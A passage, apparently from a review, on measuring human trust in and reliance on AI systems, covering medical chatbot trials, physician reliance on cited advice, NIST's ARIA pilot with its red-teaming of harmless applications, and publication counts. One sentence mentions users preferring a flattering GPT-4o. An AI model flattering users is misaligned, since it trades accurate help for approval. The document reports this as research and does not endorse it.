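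Scharowski and colleagues tested this conclusion on 1,485 adults in the United States, recruited online. Each person watched two short videos, one of an automated car and one of a chatbot, and the AI worked well in one video and failed in the other. The good car drove safely through a city, while the bad one approached a crossing and seemed not to slow down for a pedestrian. The good chatbot answered simple questions correctly, while the bad one answered that 50 is bigger than 5,000 and that the sky is brown. After each video, people filled in the questionnaire, with "AI" in place of "system".

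| Video | Trust, 1 to 7 | Distrust, 1 to 7 | Perceived risk, 0 to 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot, correct answers | 4.57 | 2.31 | 8 |
| Chatbot, false answers | 2.00 | 4.81 | 46 |
| Car, safe drive | 4.10 | 2.90 | 39 |
| Car, seems not to slow down | 2.06 | 4.95 | 89 |

The trust scores clearly separate good AI from bad, but they also illustrate Benk and colleagues' complaint. The chatbot that gets trivia wrong and the car that may hit someone have almost the same score, although people saw nearly twice as much risk in the car. The figures 2.00 and 2.06 alone don't show which system is more dangerous.

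Scharowski and colleagues used factor analysis, which examines which answers rise and fall together, to test whether trust and distrust are one attitude or two. A model with a single factor fitted badly, scoring 0.887 on an index where a good model scores at least 0.95. A model with separate factors for trust and distrust scored 0.952. The correlation between the two factors was −0.70, well short of the −1 of perfect opposites. The team advises reporting separate averages for trust and distrust, because a middling overall score could come from someone who has never used the system or from someone with good reasons both to trust and to distrust it.

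The evidence for two separate attitudes is weaker than the evidence against the single score. On another index, where good models stay below 0.06, the two-factor model scored 0.103, which is better than the other model's 0.157 but still too high. Scharowski and colleagues acknowledge that the wording may have produced the split. The distrust statements are all negative, and if some people misread or skim negative statements, those answers will cluster together whatever the topic. They also give the example of someone who both trusts and distrusts a chatbot, letting it write poems but always checking its scientific references. One attitude is enough to explain this if it can differ between tasks, as it does in Marsh's formula. A better test would be whether distrust predicts something that low trust does not, such as how often people check an answer. Scharowski and colleagues propose comparing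 how trust and distrust affect reliance.

The study is also limited by its use of videos. Participants were not in the car and did not need the chatbot's answers, so they were not vulnerable, as the researchers' definition of trust requires. The bad AI's faults were also obvious. The questionnaire may work less well for a model that makes rare and plausible mistakes, which is also a harder problem for users.

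### A scale for chatbots

Someone who talks to a chatbot every day may judge it partly as a companion. In *Revisiting Trust in the Era of Generative AI*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2025) argue that older questionnaires miss this because they ask mainly whether a system works. They drew statements from existing scales for trust in technology and for relationships between people, and they interviewed and surveyed people in China and the United States. They looked for patterns in the answers of 1,546 people and tested those patterns on 1,426 answers from another survey wave. The answers fell into four groups: affective trust (an emotional bond), competence trust, benevolence and integrity, and perceived risk.

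The result only partly matches Mayer and colleagues' model. Competence corresponds to ability, but benevolence and integrity, which are separate in the older model, merge into one factor, perhaps because users find it hard to distinguish a chatbot that means well from one that has principles. Mayer and colleagues also treated perceived risk as an influence on whether people take a chance, separate from trust itself, while the new scale counts it as a dimension of trust. A high total score could therefore mean that people think well of the chatbot, feel attached to it or see little danger in using it, and a company would need to respond differently to each.

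Sun and colleagues also grouped users by their pattern of scores and found six profiles. Averages would hide such patterns if, for example, half the users both admired a chatbot's competence and feared it, while the other half did neither. The number six comes from a statistical procedure that looks for the best way to divide people up, so it doesn't prove that users fall into six natural kinds.

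### Reviews from 2022 to 2026

The best-known criticisms of this research describe the field before ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. In April of that year, Ueno and colleagues reported that there was no standard way to measure trust in AI and that few studies used an established model of trust. Descriptions of methods often lacked detail, especially in "Wizard of Oz" experiments, where a hidden person plays the part of the machine. This is a serious omission because readers can't tell whether participants trusted a realistic imitation of an AI or a person who responded more capably than an AI would.

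*A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* narrowed 1,697 articles published between 2012 and June 2022 to 65. These used overlapping terms, the most common being "calibrated trust" in 16 articles, "appropriate reliance" in eight and "warranted trust" in six. The review tries to separate the terms. It defines trust as appropriate if it matches the system's trustworthiness, calibrated if it reached that match through correction over time, and warranted only if the trustworthiness caused it. If someone trusts an online shop because its website looks good, and the shop happens to be honest, the trust is appropriate but not warranted. That person would probably also trust a dishonest shop with an equally good website.

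More recent reviews still find the vocabulary inconsistent. Banczyk and Dibbern (2026), in *The Architecture of AI-Trust*, review 57 studies and identify five bases for trust (cognitive, emotional, moral, institutional and transitive). They also find that researchers variously treat AI as something like a person, as a technology or as a provider's product. According to *Understanding AI Trustworthiness* (2025), researchers still confuse measures of trust with measures of trustworthiness.

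Measures of reliance have improved more. In 20 of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis selected from 729 search results, participants made their own decision before seeing the AI's advice. However, the studies still measure reliance in different ways. Ten use the older counts of over- and under-reliance, ten use the newer measures based on disagreement, and two use a scheme that classifies whether the technology's influence helped or harmed the decision. The review included only studies with objective measures of appropriate reliance, so it shows how careful studies are done but not how common they are. Twenty of the studies used novices, and seven used a simulated AI. Crowd workers are convenient and can show how people in general treat advice, but they have much less to lose than a radiologist who signs a report.

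### Whom people are judging

Questionnaires about robots usually focus on the robot itself, but users' answers may reflect their opinion of whoever deployed it. In *The Social Triad Model*, Cameron, Collins and colleagues (2023) add the deployer to the user and the robot. The deployer is whoever the user sees as responsible for the robot, such as an employer, a company or a researcher. For example, workers who suspect their employer's motives for introducing a robot may express that suspicion as distrust of the machine.

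The model builds on two earlier findings. In one study, people rating a robot's social qualities sometimes chose "does not apply", and explained that the robot had no will of its own or served somebody else. In another, people blamed a robot's owner for the robot's error, but did not shift blame to a manager when a human made the same mistake. Both findings suggest that users see a robot partly as an extension of its deployer, although answers about imagined robots may not hold for a machine that someone works with every day.

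As an illustration, Cameron and colleagues compare three experiments in which people guided the same industrial robot arm to pick bolts out of narrow tubes. The participants were university staff and students in the first, non-unionised factory workers in the second, and unionised factory workers in the third. The university group had little reason to worry about the people in charge, because both belonged to the same institution and the participants' performance did not affect their jobs. A laboratory study can therefore make a robot look easier to trust than it would be in a factory. But the groups also differed in their work and experience, so the comparison can suggest that trust depends on who deploys the robot, but not how much.

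If the night staff at the district hospital believe that managers bought the pneumonia model to avoid hiring another radiologist, a clearer explanation on the screen probably won't gain their trust. A questionnaire only about the model would make their distrust of the managers look like distrust of the model.

### Trust or mere reliance

Some philosophers deny that anyone can properly trust a machine. They hold that trust includes confidence in another's goodwill, which is why people feel betrayed by a broken promise but not by a broken kettle. Because a machine has no goodwill, people can only rely on it. A similar objection appears in research on robots, where, according to Cameron and colleagues, some critics hold that questions about a robot's benevolence or integrity are irrelevant or misleading because robots can have neither.

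The objection is strongest as a claim about which attitudes make sense, but it doesn't show that users lack the attitude. Mayer and colleagues limit trust to a party "who is perceived to act and react with volition", and a person can perceive volition where there is none. A lonely user who feels that a chatbot cares about him may be mistaken, but he is still willing to be vulnerable to it, and that willingness has real consequences. The Social Triad offers another answer, since the deployer has intentions and can betray a user. On that reading, trusting the deployer's goodwill may be sensible even though trusting the machine's is misplaced.

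Researchers can also reply that they don't need to settle the dispute, because they can count how often the doctor follows wrong advice whether they call it trust or reliance. Benk and colleagues suggest something similar, but their reason is that trust is hard to measure. One option they propose is for researchers to stop trying to define and measure trust in advance and instead study what might enable it, such as whether an explanation is useful and whether people can criticise the AI's output.

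This reply works for behaviour but not for questionnaires, because a statement that the system is deceptive makes sense only if a machine can deceive. Someone who disagrees with the statement might mean that the AI is honest, or that honesty doesn't apply to it. The word "trust" also matters outside research. A hospital asks more of patients when it asks them to trust its model than when it asks them to rely on it for a particular task, and it gives them less idea of what they are entitled to expect.

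### Steady trust in a system that fails people

Trust research measures what people think of a system and whether they act on its advice, but a test of social robustness also has to measure the results they get. Suppose three cities give tenants the same chatbot to help them contest rent increases. In each city, its legal advice is correct, and tenants rate their trust in it at 5.5 out of 7 and follow nine in ten of its recommendations. In two cities, 80 of every 100 tenants who ask for help file their objection on time. In the third, 45 do, because objections must go to an office that opens only on weekday mornings, when most tenants are at work. The tenants there blame the office or themselves and go on trusting the chatbot.

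These numbers are invented, but they show why good scores on every measure of trust and reliance would not be enough. The tenants in the third city are right to trust and accept the advice, so nearly all of their decisions count as appropriate reliance, yet the change of setting has still cut the result almost in half. Conversely, doctors at North hospital might lose faith in the pneumonia model after one notorious mistake and check every image themselves, but still treat patients on time.

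Trust that is calibrated to a system's limits doesn't guarantee a good result either. A patient who correctly believes that a chatbot is wrong half the time may still follow its advice, and be badly served by it, if she can't get an appointment with a doctor.

To test social robustness, the cities would have to record how many objections arrive on time and compare the figures across settings. The trust scores would then help explain the difference. Since tenants in the third city believed the advice and tried to follow it, that city should look at the office's opening hours before it pays for a better chatbot.

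## What tests with users show

A late treatment or a missed deadline is a final result, and a final result doesn't show which step failed. Suppose people with a health problem ask a chatbot what to do. They supply the facts it needs 70 per cent of the time. Given those facts, the model answers correctly 95 per cent of the time, and people act on a correct answer 60 per cent of the time. The share who end up doing the right thing is

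0.70 × 0.95 × 0.60 = 0.399

or about 40 per cent, although a test of the model's outputs would give it a score of 95.

| What changes | Facts supplied, % | Correct answers, % | Correct answers acted on, % | Success, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 70 | 95 | 60 | 40 |
| A more accurate model | 70 | 99 | 60 | 42 |
| Users supply more of the facts | 90 | 95 | 60 | 51 |
| Users act on more correct answers | 70 | 95 | 80 | 53 |

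Even a perfect model would bring success only to 42 per cent, because users would still leave out facts and ignore good advice.

These numbers are invented, and the calculation is greatly simplified. It assumes that anyone who leaves out a needed fact, gets a wrong answer or ignores a right one always fails. That is too pessimistic, since people also have common sense. If 30 per cent of the people counted as failing succeeded anyway, the starting success rate would be 58 per cent. The more accurate model would then add 1.2 percentage points instead of 1.7, and better uptake would add 9.3 instead of 13.3, so the gain from better uptake would still be about eight times as large.

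The assumption that each rate can change without affecting the others is less safe. A better model may raise more than its own accuracy, because questions such as "Did the headache start suddenly?" get more facts out of users. Changes that persuade people to accept more correct answers may also persuade them to accept more wrong ones. The calculation leaves out that danger because it counts every wrong answer as a failure, whether or not the user accepts it.

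### The Oxford trial

Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, compared models working alone with people using the same models. They wrote ten medical scenarios with doctors, ranging from a common cold to bleeding on the brain. In one, a young man gets a severe headache after a night out with friends. In another, a new mother is constantly exhausted and out of breath. The 1,298 participants had to imagine being at home in such a situation, work out what might be wrong and choose what to do, such as calling a doctor or going to hospital.

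The researchers recruited participants online and selected them to reflect the demographics of British adults, according to *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice* (Bean, Rocher and colleagues, 2026). They assigned each person at random to one of four groups. Three groups used a language model, either GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, according to Nature Asia's *LLMs may not improve public medical decision-making* (2026). People in the control group used whatever they normally would, such as a search engine.

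| | Identified a relevant condition | Chose the right course of action |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the models | Under 34.5% | Under 44.2% |

The people with a chatbot did no better than the control group on either measure. *Exploring patient trust in clinical advice from AI-driven LLMs like ChatGPT*, a 2024 paper since revised to cover newer work, reports that they were worse at identifying conditions. This difference affects how to read the Oxford team's summary that people are "better off" without chatbots. The lack of improvement in choosing a course of action supports the claim that the chatbots were useless for that task, but not that they did harm. The case for harm rests on the results for identifying conditions.

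The two columns of figures also point to different faults. The models working alone identified a relevant condition in 94.9 per cent of cases, but users working with them did so in no more than 34.5 per cent, about 36 per cent of the models' rate. If the simple calculation above described the trial exactly, this could mean that people supplied the needed facts 60 per cent of the time and accepted 60 per cent of the correct answers. For the course of action, the models alone were wrong in 44 of 100 cases, so even a user who followed every instruction would have done badly, and more accurate models could have helped a lot.

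The researchers read 30 of the conversations to find out what went wrong. Participants often gave the models incomplete or incorrect information, and the models sometimes produced misleading information. The models also gave good and poor recommendations together, and participants struggled to tell them apart. Thirty conversations are enough to show that these problems occur, but too few to estimate how much of the loss each one caused.

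Bean and colleagues also found that answers changed dramatically with participants' wording, for instance when someone mentioned returning from Saudi Arabia or said a headache had developed "suddenly". These details add medical information, unlike the changes in tests that reword a prompt without altering its meaning. A sudden severe headache is a recognised warning sign, and a recent journey can point to an infection, so a doctor's advice might change too. In such cases, the problem may be that many people don't know which details matter, more than that the model is sensitive to wording.

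The researchers who ran the trial also checked whether multiple-choice benchmarks, or conversations in which software plays the patient, could predict the failures they saw with real people, and neither could. Simulations like the one Laban and colleagues built are still useful for putting many models through identical conversations, but this result is a good reason not to treat a simulated success rate as an estimate of how often the public will succeed.

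### Would newer models do better?

All three models in the trial were old by the time the results appeared in February 2026, so 34.5 per cent is not a reliable estimate of the success rate of people who use a current chatbot. But the models' age matters less for identifying conditions than for the trial's other task, because a model that already identifies 94.9 per cent of conditions without users has only about five points left to gain on that test. To help people identify conditions, a newer model would have to be better at conversation, by asking for missing facts and giving one clear recommendation instead of several mixed ones. Newer models may well be better at this, which a new trial could establish but a higher benchmark score could not.

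Models have more room to improve at choosing the course of action, and there is some evidence that they still need to. *Safety Audit of a Large Language Model for Lay Self-Triage* tested a general-purpose model alone on Japanese descriptions of symptoms. In urgent cases, the model repeatedly failed to give suitably urgent advice despite clear danger signs, and this persisted across different patient personas. Settings that removed nearly all the randomness made its answers more reproducible but didn't fix the problem. One model's failure doesn't prove that all current models share it, but it means the Oxford figure of 56.3 per cent can't simply be dismissed as outdated.

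It is also unclear what "the model alone" means when a company sells the same model in several forms. *Challenges of Auditing* (2026) compares OpenAI's GPT-5.3 in ordinary ChatGPT, in the separate ChatGPT Health service and through the programming interface that developers use. It also compares GPT-5.4 in ChatGPT and through the interface. The researchers submitted 50 real patient questions three times in each of the five conditions, always in a new session with no history or personal data. Even if the model is the same, the instructions, tools and safeguards around it can differ, so a score that an auditor gets through the programming interface may not hold for the product on a patient's phone.

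Researchers can try to keep a trial current by adding new models while it runs. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) describes a randomised trial of beginners doing laboratory work such as cell culture. One group had only the internet, and the other also had the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. When GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 came out during the study, the second group got those too. The result therefore reflects the combined effect of a changing set of models, and nobody can say how much any one of them contributed.

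### Doctors and medical students

The Oxford trial's participants were untrained, which is appropriate for a study of how the public uses chatbots for medical questions, since most people will never take a course in it. But their lack of training is a valid objection to applying the result to hospitals. Three studies of people with medical training suggest that training can help but doesn't guarantee a benefit.

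Goh and colleagues ran a trial with 50 physicians in 2024. According to *Exploring patient trust in clinical advice from AI-driven LLMs like ChatGPT*, access to a language model did not significantly improve the physicians' diagnostic reasoning compared with conventional resources. The model did well on its own. So a capable model can fail to help even users who know which symptoms matter.

*Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology* reports a much more favourable result from a randomised trial with 68 students. Those with a model put the correct diagnosis first in 77.5 per cent of cases, compared with 32.4 per cent in the control group. The largest difference was in a case of granulomatosis with polyangiitis, a rare inflammation of the blood vessels, where 85.3 per cent of the students with a model got the diagnosis right and nobody in the control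 group did. A model helps most when users don't know the answer but can recognise and describe the relevant findings, and medical students are probably in that position more often than either the public or experienced doctors. Nearly all the students in the trial (95.6 per cent) had also used language models before, so it can't separate the effect of medical knowledge from that of practice with chatbots. Comparing it with the Oxford trial can't either, because the cases and models also differ.

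*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) reports results that fall between these. In the study, 46 physicians gave 736 answers. They were correct 70.8 per cent of the time without help and 82.6 per cent with a model. Each unaided answer was compared with a later answer to the same case, so part of the gain may come from considering the case a second time.

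The study's more interesting finding is that physicians accepted far more of the model's advice, both good and bad, when it came with a source that supported it. When only the model was right, they switched to its answer 77 per cent of the time with such a source and 34 per cent otherwise (relative AI reliance). When only the physicians were right, they kept their own answer 35 per cent of the time with such a source and 92 per cent otherwise (relative self-reliance).

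Whether that exchange is worthwhile depends on how often the model is right when the two disagree. Take 100 disagreements in which exactly one side is right, and apply the study's rates:

| Disagreements in which the model is right, of 100 | Correct final answers without a supporting source | Correct final answers with one |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 75 | 48 |
| 57 | 59 | 59 |
| 80 | 46 | 69 |

Citations improve the final answers above the break-even point of 57 and make them worse below it. This would be a serious problem for a hospital whose model does well on common illnesses but badly on rare ones, because showing sources would help patients with common illnesses and harm those with rare ones. However, the calculation is valid only if the citations cause the difference, which isn't certain. The physicians judged whether a source supported the answer, and someone who already finds an answer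 convincing may be more inclined to see support for it.

These mixed results fit the pattern in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), which pooled the results of many experiments. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but worse than either the people or the AI alone, whichever was better. Losses tended to occur in tasks that involved making a decision, and gains in tasks that involved creating something. The Oxford trial's result was worse than this average, because its participants also did no better than people without a model.

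The relevant comparison depends on the decision being made. A hospital that will keep its doctors in any case needs to know whether they do better with the model than without it, and they did, scoring 82.6 per cent against 70.8. A health service considering letting the model decide alone would need the model's own score, and would need to know who would catch its mistakes. A test of social robustness has to compare people who have the model with people who don't, for the same reason as at East hospital.

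### Clinics and imagined illnesses

Nobody in the Oxford trial was ill. A person with a pounding headache may try harder than a volunteer, or may be too frightened to type a sensible question. The scenarios also described the symptoms for the participants, while real patients have to notice their symptoms and put them into words. The artificial setting could therefore have made the chatbots look worse or better than they are in practice, and the trial cannot show which. It also ended once participants had decided what to do, so it did not measure what would have happened to a patient who acted on that decision.

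This objection doesn't apply to the Thai clinics mentioned earlier, where the patients were real. Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020), in *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System*, watched and interviewed the nurses who photographed patients' eyes there and used Google's system to screen for diabetic retinopathy. The system rejected poor-quality photographs, and under the accompanying study's rules, patients without a gradable image had to see a specialist elsewhere. This frustrated nurses who saw nothing wrong with a slightly dark picture. Slow internet connections held up the queue. Some nurses discouraged patients from taking part, to spare them a long and unnecessary trip.

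An engineer could have discovered the problem with dark photographs by testing the model on them, but that test would not have shown that a nurse would steer her patients away from the study. Her decision depends on how far patients must travel and what a day's travel costs them, and the images don't contain that information. A more accurate model might accept more of the photographs and so spare some patients the journey, but it would not improve the internet connection.

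Unlike the Oxford trial, fieldwork of this kind can reveal problems that nobody thought to put into an experiment. But without similar clinics that don't use the system for comparison, it can't show how many patients went untreated because of the system. A trial in real clinics could do both, but few research teams can afford one.

### After a mistake

A model's mistakes can also change how people treat its later answers. In the constructed example, if one bad answer lowers the share of correct advice that people follow from 60 to 40 per cent, success falls from 40 to 27 per cent, even though the model is as accurate as before. Several experiments have studied how people react to mistakes, though mostly by asking them about trust.

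In *How Misclassification Severity and Timing Influence User Trust in AI Image Classification*, Freel, Pias and colleagues (2025) asked 364 people to work with a simulated image classifier. Some played military operators looking for security risks, and others played moderators protecting children on social media. Each person saw 14 images. For some the classifier made no mistakes, and for the rest it wrongly flagged one harmless image, which came first, last or at a random point. The mistake was either severe or minor, according to earlier ratings from 117 other people. At the end, participants rated their trust in the classifier on a five-point scale.

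Both the timing and the severity of the mistake affected trust, and the order of the outputs seemed to matter especially in the low-risk setting. Freel and colleagues warn that a company could exploit this by arranging for a session to end with a good output. Earlier research with robots had produced conflicting results about timing. In one study, trust fell most when the robot failed at the end of a task, while in another, severe mistakes reduced trust most when they came at the beginning.

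Rating the classifier lower when its mistake came last rather than first isn't plainly irrational, even though it got 13 of 14 images right in both cases and calibrated trust would seem to require the same rating. A reputation system that gradually forgets old ratings also gives recent mistakes more weight. If each new result reduces the weight of earlier ones by a tenth, expected trust is 0.87 when the only mistake came first and 0.79 when it came last. Without forgetting, it is 0.88 in both cases. Giving more weight to recent mistakes makes sense for a system that may be getting worse, although this simulated classifier wasn't. A lower rating after a severe mistake is easier to defend, since worse consequences are a reason for more caution.

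The objection that the task is artificial is strong here, at least for the military setting. The participants were volunteers from a recruitment website with nothing at stake, and trained operators see far more than 14 images. Each of the 16 experimental conditions also had only about 23 people. We may also learn little from a single false alarm about the night staff at the district hospital, because their problem is repeated false alarms.

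In the master's thesis *Comparing Trust Development in Human and Robot Collaboration* at Delft University of Technology, Guo (2026) asked whether people judge a robot's mistake more harshly than a person's. Participants built structures out of blocks over three rounds, with guidance from either a human-looking robot or a person secretly working for the experimenter. The first round went well. In the second, the teammate's instructions contained a deliberate error. The teammate then apologised, explained the error and promised to do better before the third round. Participants filled in a questionnaire about trust after each round.

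Trust in the robot started lower than trust in the person, but it fell less and returned to its starting level, while trust in the person didn't fully recover. Guo had expected trust in the robot to fall more, because earlier research suggested that people expect machines to be perfect. Trust in the person may have fallen further partly because it started higher. Guo also found participants through friends, some of whom played the human teammate, which could have given the human an early advantage.

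The robot's recovery was less complete than the total scores suggest. Participants came to see it as more benevolent, but the gap between their willingness to rely on it and on the other teammate widened again in the last round. An apology can apparently improve people's opinion of a robot without making them equally willing to rely on it, and that willingness is what matters for the result they get.

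In July 2026, Topoglu and colleagues published a related experiment, *Multilevel Dynamics of the Brain, Hormones, Mind, and Behavior in Social Human-Robot Interaction*, in *Science Robotics*. According to Criminal Law Library Blog's *When Humanlike Robots Make Mistakes*, 50 men each spent about two and a half hours talking and making decisions with Pepper, a robot with a humanlike upper body. Pepper made eye contact, nodded, gestured and said things like "uh-huh" with half of the men, and stayed still while giving comparable spoken answers with the other half. In some conversations Pepper behaved sensibly, and in others it interrupted, made irrelevant remarks or gave badly reasoned suggestions.

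After Pepper made errors, the men became less willing to accept its recommendations whether or not it was expressive, but their bodily responses differed. When the expressive robot made errors, activity rose in parts of the brain that help people notice broken expectations and infer what others intend. Levels of the hormone oxytocin also rose, although the men reported less trust. Ayaz, one of the researchers, suggests that people may see a still robot's error as a technical fault but take an expressive robot's error more like a personal slight.

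That interpretation needs some caution because the brain measurements were exploratory. Interrupting someone is also rude in itself, so the experiment doesn't compare a social offence with a purely technical failure. The behavioural finding is more directly useful. If people stop taking advice from an unreliable robot however charming it is, a designer who wants them to keep taking good advice should work on reliability before gestures. It is not yet known whether the same holds for women, other cultures or other robots.

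Because the researchers scripted the mistakes in these three experiments, better models don't weaken the results as they do the Oxford figures. A newer model may make such mistakes less often, but people will still have to decide what to do when it makes one.

### NIST's attempt to score contextual robustness

Each study so far has used its own design, which makes it hard to compare systems. NIST has tried to develop a common procedure through its Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) programme. It planned for the pilot to produce measures of "technical and societal robustness", and its *ARIA Design Document* describes an environment that simulates real use to find out how, when and for whom risks materialise.

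*Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)* (Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, 2025) reports on the pilot, for which five organisations submitted seven applications. NIST chose harmless tasks to stand in for dangerous ones. In TV Spoilers, the application had to discuss a series without giving away the plot, just as it might have to protect private or hazardous information. In Meal Planner, it had to respect dietary needs, which represented risks from personalisation such as harmful bias. In Pathfinder, it had to plan a trip without inventing places or routes, which tested for the risk of stating falsehoods confidently.

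The pilot tested applications in three ways:

1. In model testing, an engineer runs fixed prompts. One asks for the plot of *Friends* with no spoilers after a particular episode, and another asks how to make hamburgers and hot dogs for someone with a nut allergy.
2. In red teaming, people try to make the application break its rules, for example by coaxing it into driving directions from San Diego to Honolulu.
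3. In field testing, people use the application for an ordinary purpose of their own, such as planning a meal they might eat, and stop when they have what they need.

Red teamers and field testers then answered a questionnaire, and seven trained annotators annotated 508 dialogues (NIST, 2025). The annotators recorded a violation whenever an application released forbidden information or withheld information it should have given. In one set of 964 judgements, they found 185 violations and 445 cases without one, and they couldn't decide in 111. The question didn't apply in the remaining 223 because of their answer to an earlier one. The 111 undecided cases show that even trained readers with written rules often can't tell whether a chatbot has broken them.

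NIST combines the ratings into the Contextual Robustness Index, or CoRIx. Contextual robustness is NIST's usual definition of robustness, with real settings and users' expectations explicitly included among the circumstances. *Branching Out* (Greenberg, Hall and colleagues, 2025) explains the calculation. NIST converts every rating to a scale from 0 to 10, where 10 is the highest risk. It summarises the answers to each question, then averages the questions to get one score for annotators and another for users, except that it uses the median for field testers' answers. The average of the two scores is the result for each kind of testing, and the highest of the three results is the overall score. For the travel planner, the red-teaming score was 3.52 from annotators and 2.24 from the red teamers. The average, 2.88, is higher than the results for the other two kinds of testing, so it is the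 overall score.

| Application | Model testing | Red teaming | Field testing | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, travel planning | 0.72 | 2.88 | 2.36 | 2.88 |
| B, television summaries | 2.29 | 3.55 | 4.29 | 4.29 |
| C, meal planning | 6.30 | 3.39 | 2.80 | 6.30 |

These scores draw on 19 field testers, 51 red teamers and 196 sessions. Each application did a different task, and the pilot didn't measure the uncertainty in the scores, so they don't show that the travel planner is the best of the three. Greenberg and colleagues use them to describe the applications, not to rank them.

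Taking the highest result is a cautious rule, since a good result in one test can't offset a bad one in another. For the meal planner, though, it means that the overall 6.30 comes entirely from the fixed prompts, in a test without any users. The field-testing result could double from 2.80 to 5.60 and the index of contextual robustness would stay the same. Greenberg and colleagues point out that the high figure rests on a small sample, and they consider several explanations. Users may have missed faults that the annotators noticed, the application may cope badly with single scripted messages, or the prompts may not resemble what people ask when they plan a meal. The last seems quite possible, since one prompt opens with "Actually, this is what I meant" and another is a complaint that there is no cheese in the ingredients, and neither makes much sense without an earlier exchange.

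The television application shows a different problem. Its task was to avoid revealing spoilers, and at least half its field testers strongly disagreed that it had revealed any, so that question got the best possible score of 0. But testers gave middling marks for helpfulness, completeness and satisfaction, each of which became a 5. Because the median of the five answers in the index is also 5, the good result on spoilers had no effect on the users' score. A designer who looked only at the overall score of 4.29 would not learn that the application did well on spoilers but had middling results on those other three questions. NIST publishes every branch of the calculation, which makes this difference visible and is a real advantage over publishing a single score.

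More fundamentally, CoRIx does not measure robustness as Freiesleben and Grote define it, which requires comparing a property before and after a disturbance. The index reports how bad the ratings are, not how much they change. An application that was equally poor for everybody would get a high risk score even though its performance was stable. To measure robustness in this sense, NIST would need to test the same application on the same task with different groups of users or in different settings, and then report how much performance dropped.

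The pilot also didn't measure outcomes for users. Field testers said how likely they were to cook the recommended meal, but nobody checked whether the meal was safe for them to eat. Their satisfaction is a weak substitute for that check, as OpenAI found when users liked the flattering version of GPT-4o. The questionnaire included questions about whether people trusted the application and could rely on it. Those answers don't count toward the index, which is sensible because trust in an application isn't evidence that it works.

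NIST plans to cover a wider range of contexts, measure uncertainty and consider giving some questions more weight than others. It also wants to decide before testing which questions will count towards which property, which it did only afterwards in the pilot. In August 2026 it published a draft of *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems*, a four-stage method that organisations can use to design their own assessments of a system's real-world effects. An ARIA planning manual followed in September. If each organisation designs its own assessment, the tests should fit local conditions better, but it will be harder to compare a model's results in one hospital with its results in another.

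## Whether the social side has been studied less

"Studied less" can mean at least three things, and each needs its own evidence:

1. Researchers have published less about the social side.
2. They agree less on how to define and measure it.
3. Organisations use social measures less when they evaluate systems already in use.

These claims can be true or false independently. For example, thousands of papers in a field can all define their subject differently, and a small field can agree on a precise test that no company runs.

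### Counting papers

A well-known tally on the technical side is the researcher Nicholas Carlini's list of papers about adversarial examples. In a reading list for newcomers, last updated in November 2019, Carlini (2018) put the total at more than 1,000. The full list had 13,697 entries when it stopped updating in September 2025, according to Waseda University's *New pages*. The group behind that page now continues the list, using a classifier trained on Carlini's entries to pick papers. It lists another 2,806 from 15 September 2025 to 1 September 2026, or about eight a day. These include work on poisoned training data and on jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to break its rules), so the old and new totals may not cover quite the same subject.

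The closest equivalent on the social side is a count of trust studies. For *Twenty-Four Years of Empirical Research on Trust in AI*, Benk, Kerstan and colleagues (2023) searched five databases for peer-reviewed studies from 2000 to 2023 that measured people's trust in AI. They started with 15,144 records, read 1,478 articles in full and kept 1,156. The number of studies published grew every year from 2011 to 2018 and rose steeply in 2021, but growth slowed in 2022 and 2023.

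Carlini's list is almost twelve times as long as that collection, but the two were compiled differently. Carlini called his list unfiltered, while Benk and colleagues accepted only studies with real participants and an adequate account of their methods. Before screening, their search had found more records than Carlini's list has entries, although many were duplicates or irrelevant. Carlini's list also covers almost two more years. These differences don't seem large enough to explain the gap. If the number of trust studies had doubled since 2023, the list would still be about six times as long. The original totals would be equal only if about eleven of every twelve papers on Carlini's list failed a screening as strict as the one for trust.

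So there is much less research on user trust than on technical robustness, of which adversarial examples are only one part, but research on user trust isn't scarce. *The Many Facets of Trust in AI* (2022) says that "precious little research" has focused specifically on the subject, and Sousa and colleagues called user trust underexplored a year later. The 2022 paper may be right about work that examines the concept of trust closely, since some of the most-cited studies in the collection treat trust as one item among several. If the claim is about the total amount of research, it is hard to reconcile with 1,156 studies.

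The fields and countries that produce this research may matter more for social robustness than the number of studies. Technology-focused fields such as computer science and robotics produced 57.8 per cent of the studies, compared with 17.8 per cent from psychology and the social sciences. Law and public policy contributed eight articles. About four in five articles came from rich Western countries. A claim that results are stable across different users and settings needs evidence from different users and settings, and many more studies of American students would add little such evidence.

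### Counting words

In *Trust Issues*, Toney-Wails, Curlee and Probasco (2024) used software to identify about 2.3 million AI papers from 2010 to 2021, and found 322,209 whose title or abstract contained at least one term associated with trustworthy AI. In 2021, "reliability" appeared in 14,812 papers and "accountability" in 276. "Robustness" was also among the five most common terms, while "fairness" and "transparency" were among the five rarest. In ten policy documents from Australia, Canada, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States, however, accountability was one of the most frequent terms.

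The ratio exaggerates the difference. Toney-Wails and colleagues read the abstracts of the 50 most-cited papers from 2021 for each term. About a third of the reliability papers were about using AI to make something else more reliable, such as a tunnel-boring machine. Halving the figure for reliability to allow for such cases would still leave a ratio of 27 to 1. Counts of social-sounding words can be misleading too. In nearly two thirds of the papers that mentioned "bias", the word referred to a technical feature of the model, as in "weights and biases", not prejudice.

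A more basic problem is that none of these words refers specifically to social robustness. Accountability concerns who answers for harm, not whether a patient still gets treatment when the night shift takes over. A study of ignored alarms might use neither "accountability" nor "robustness" in its abstract. The count also ends in 2021, before chatbots were widely used.

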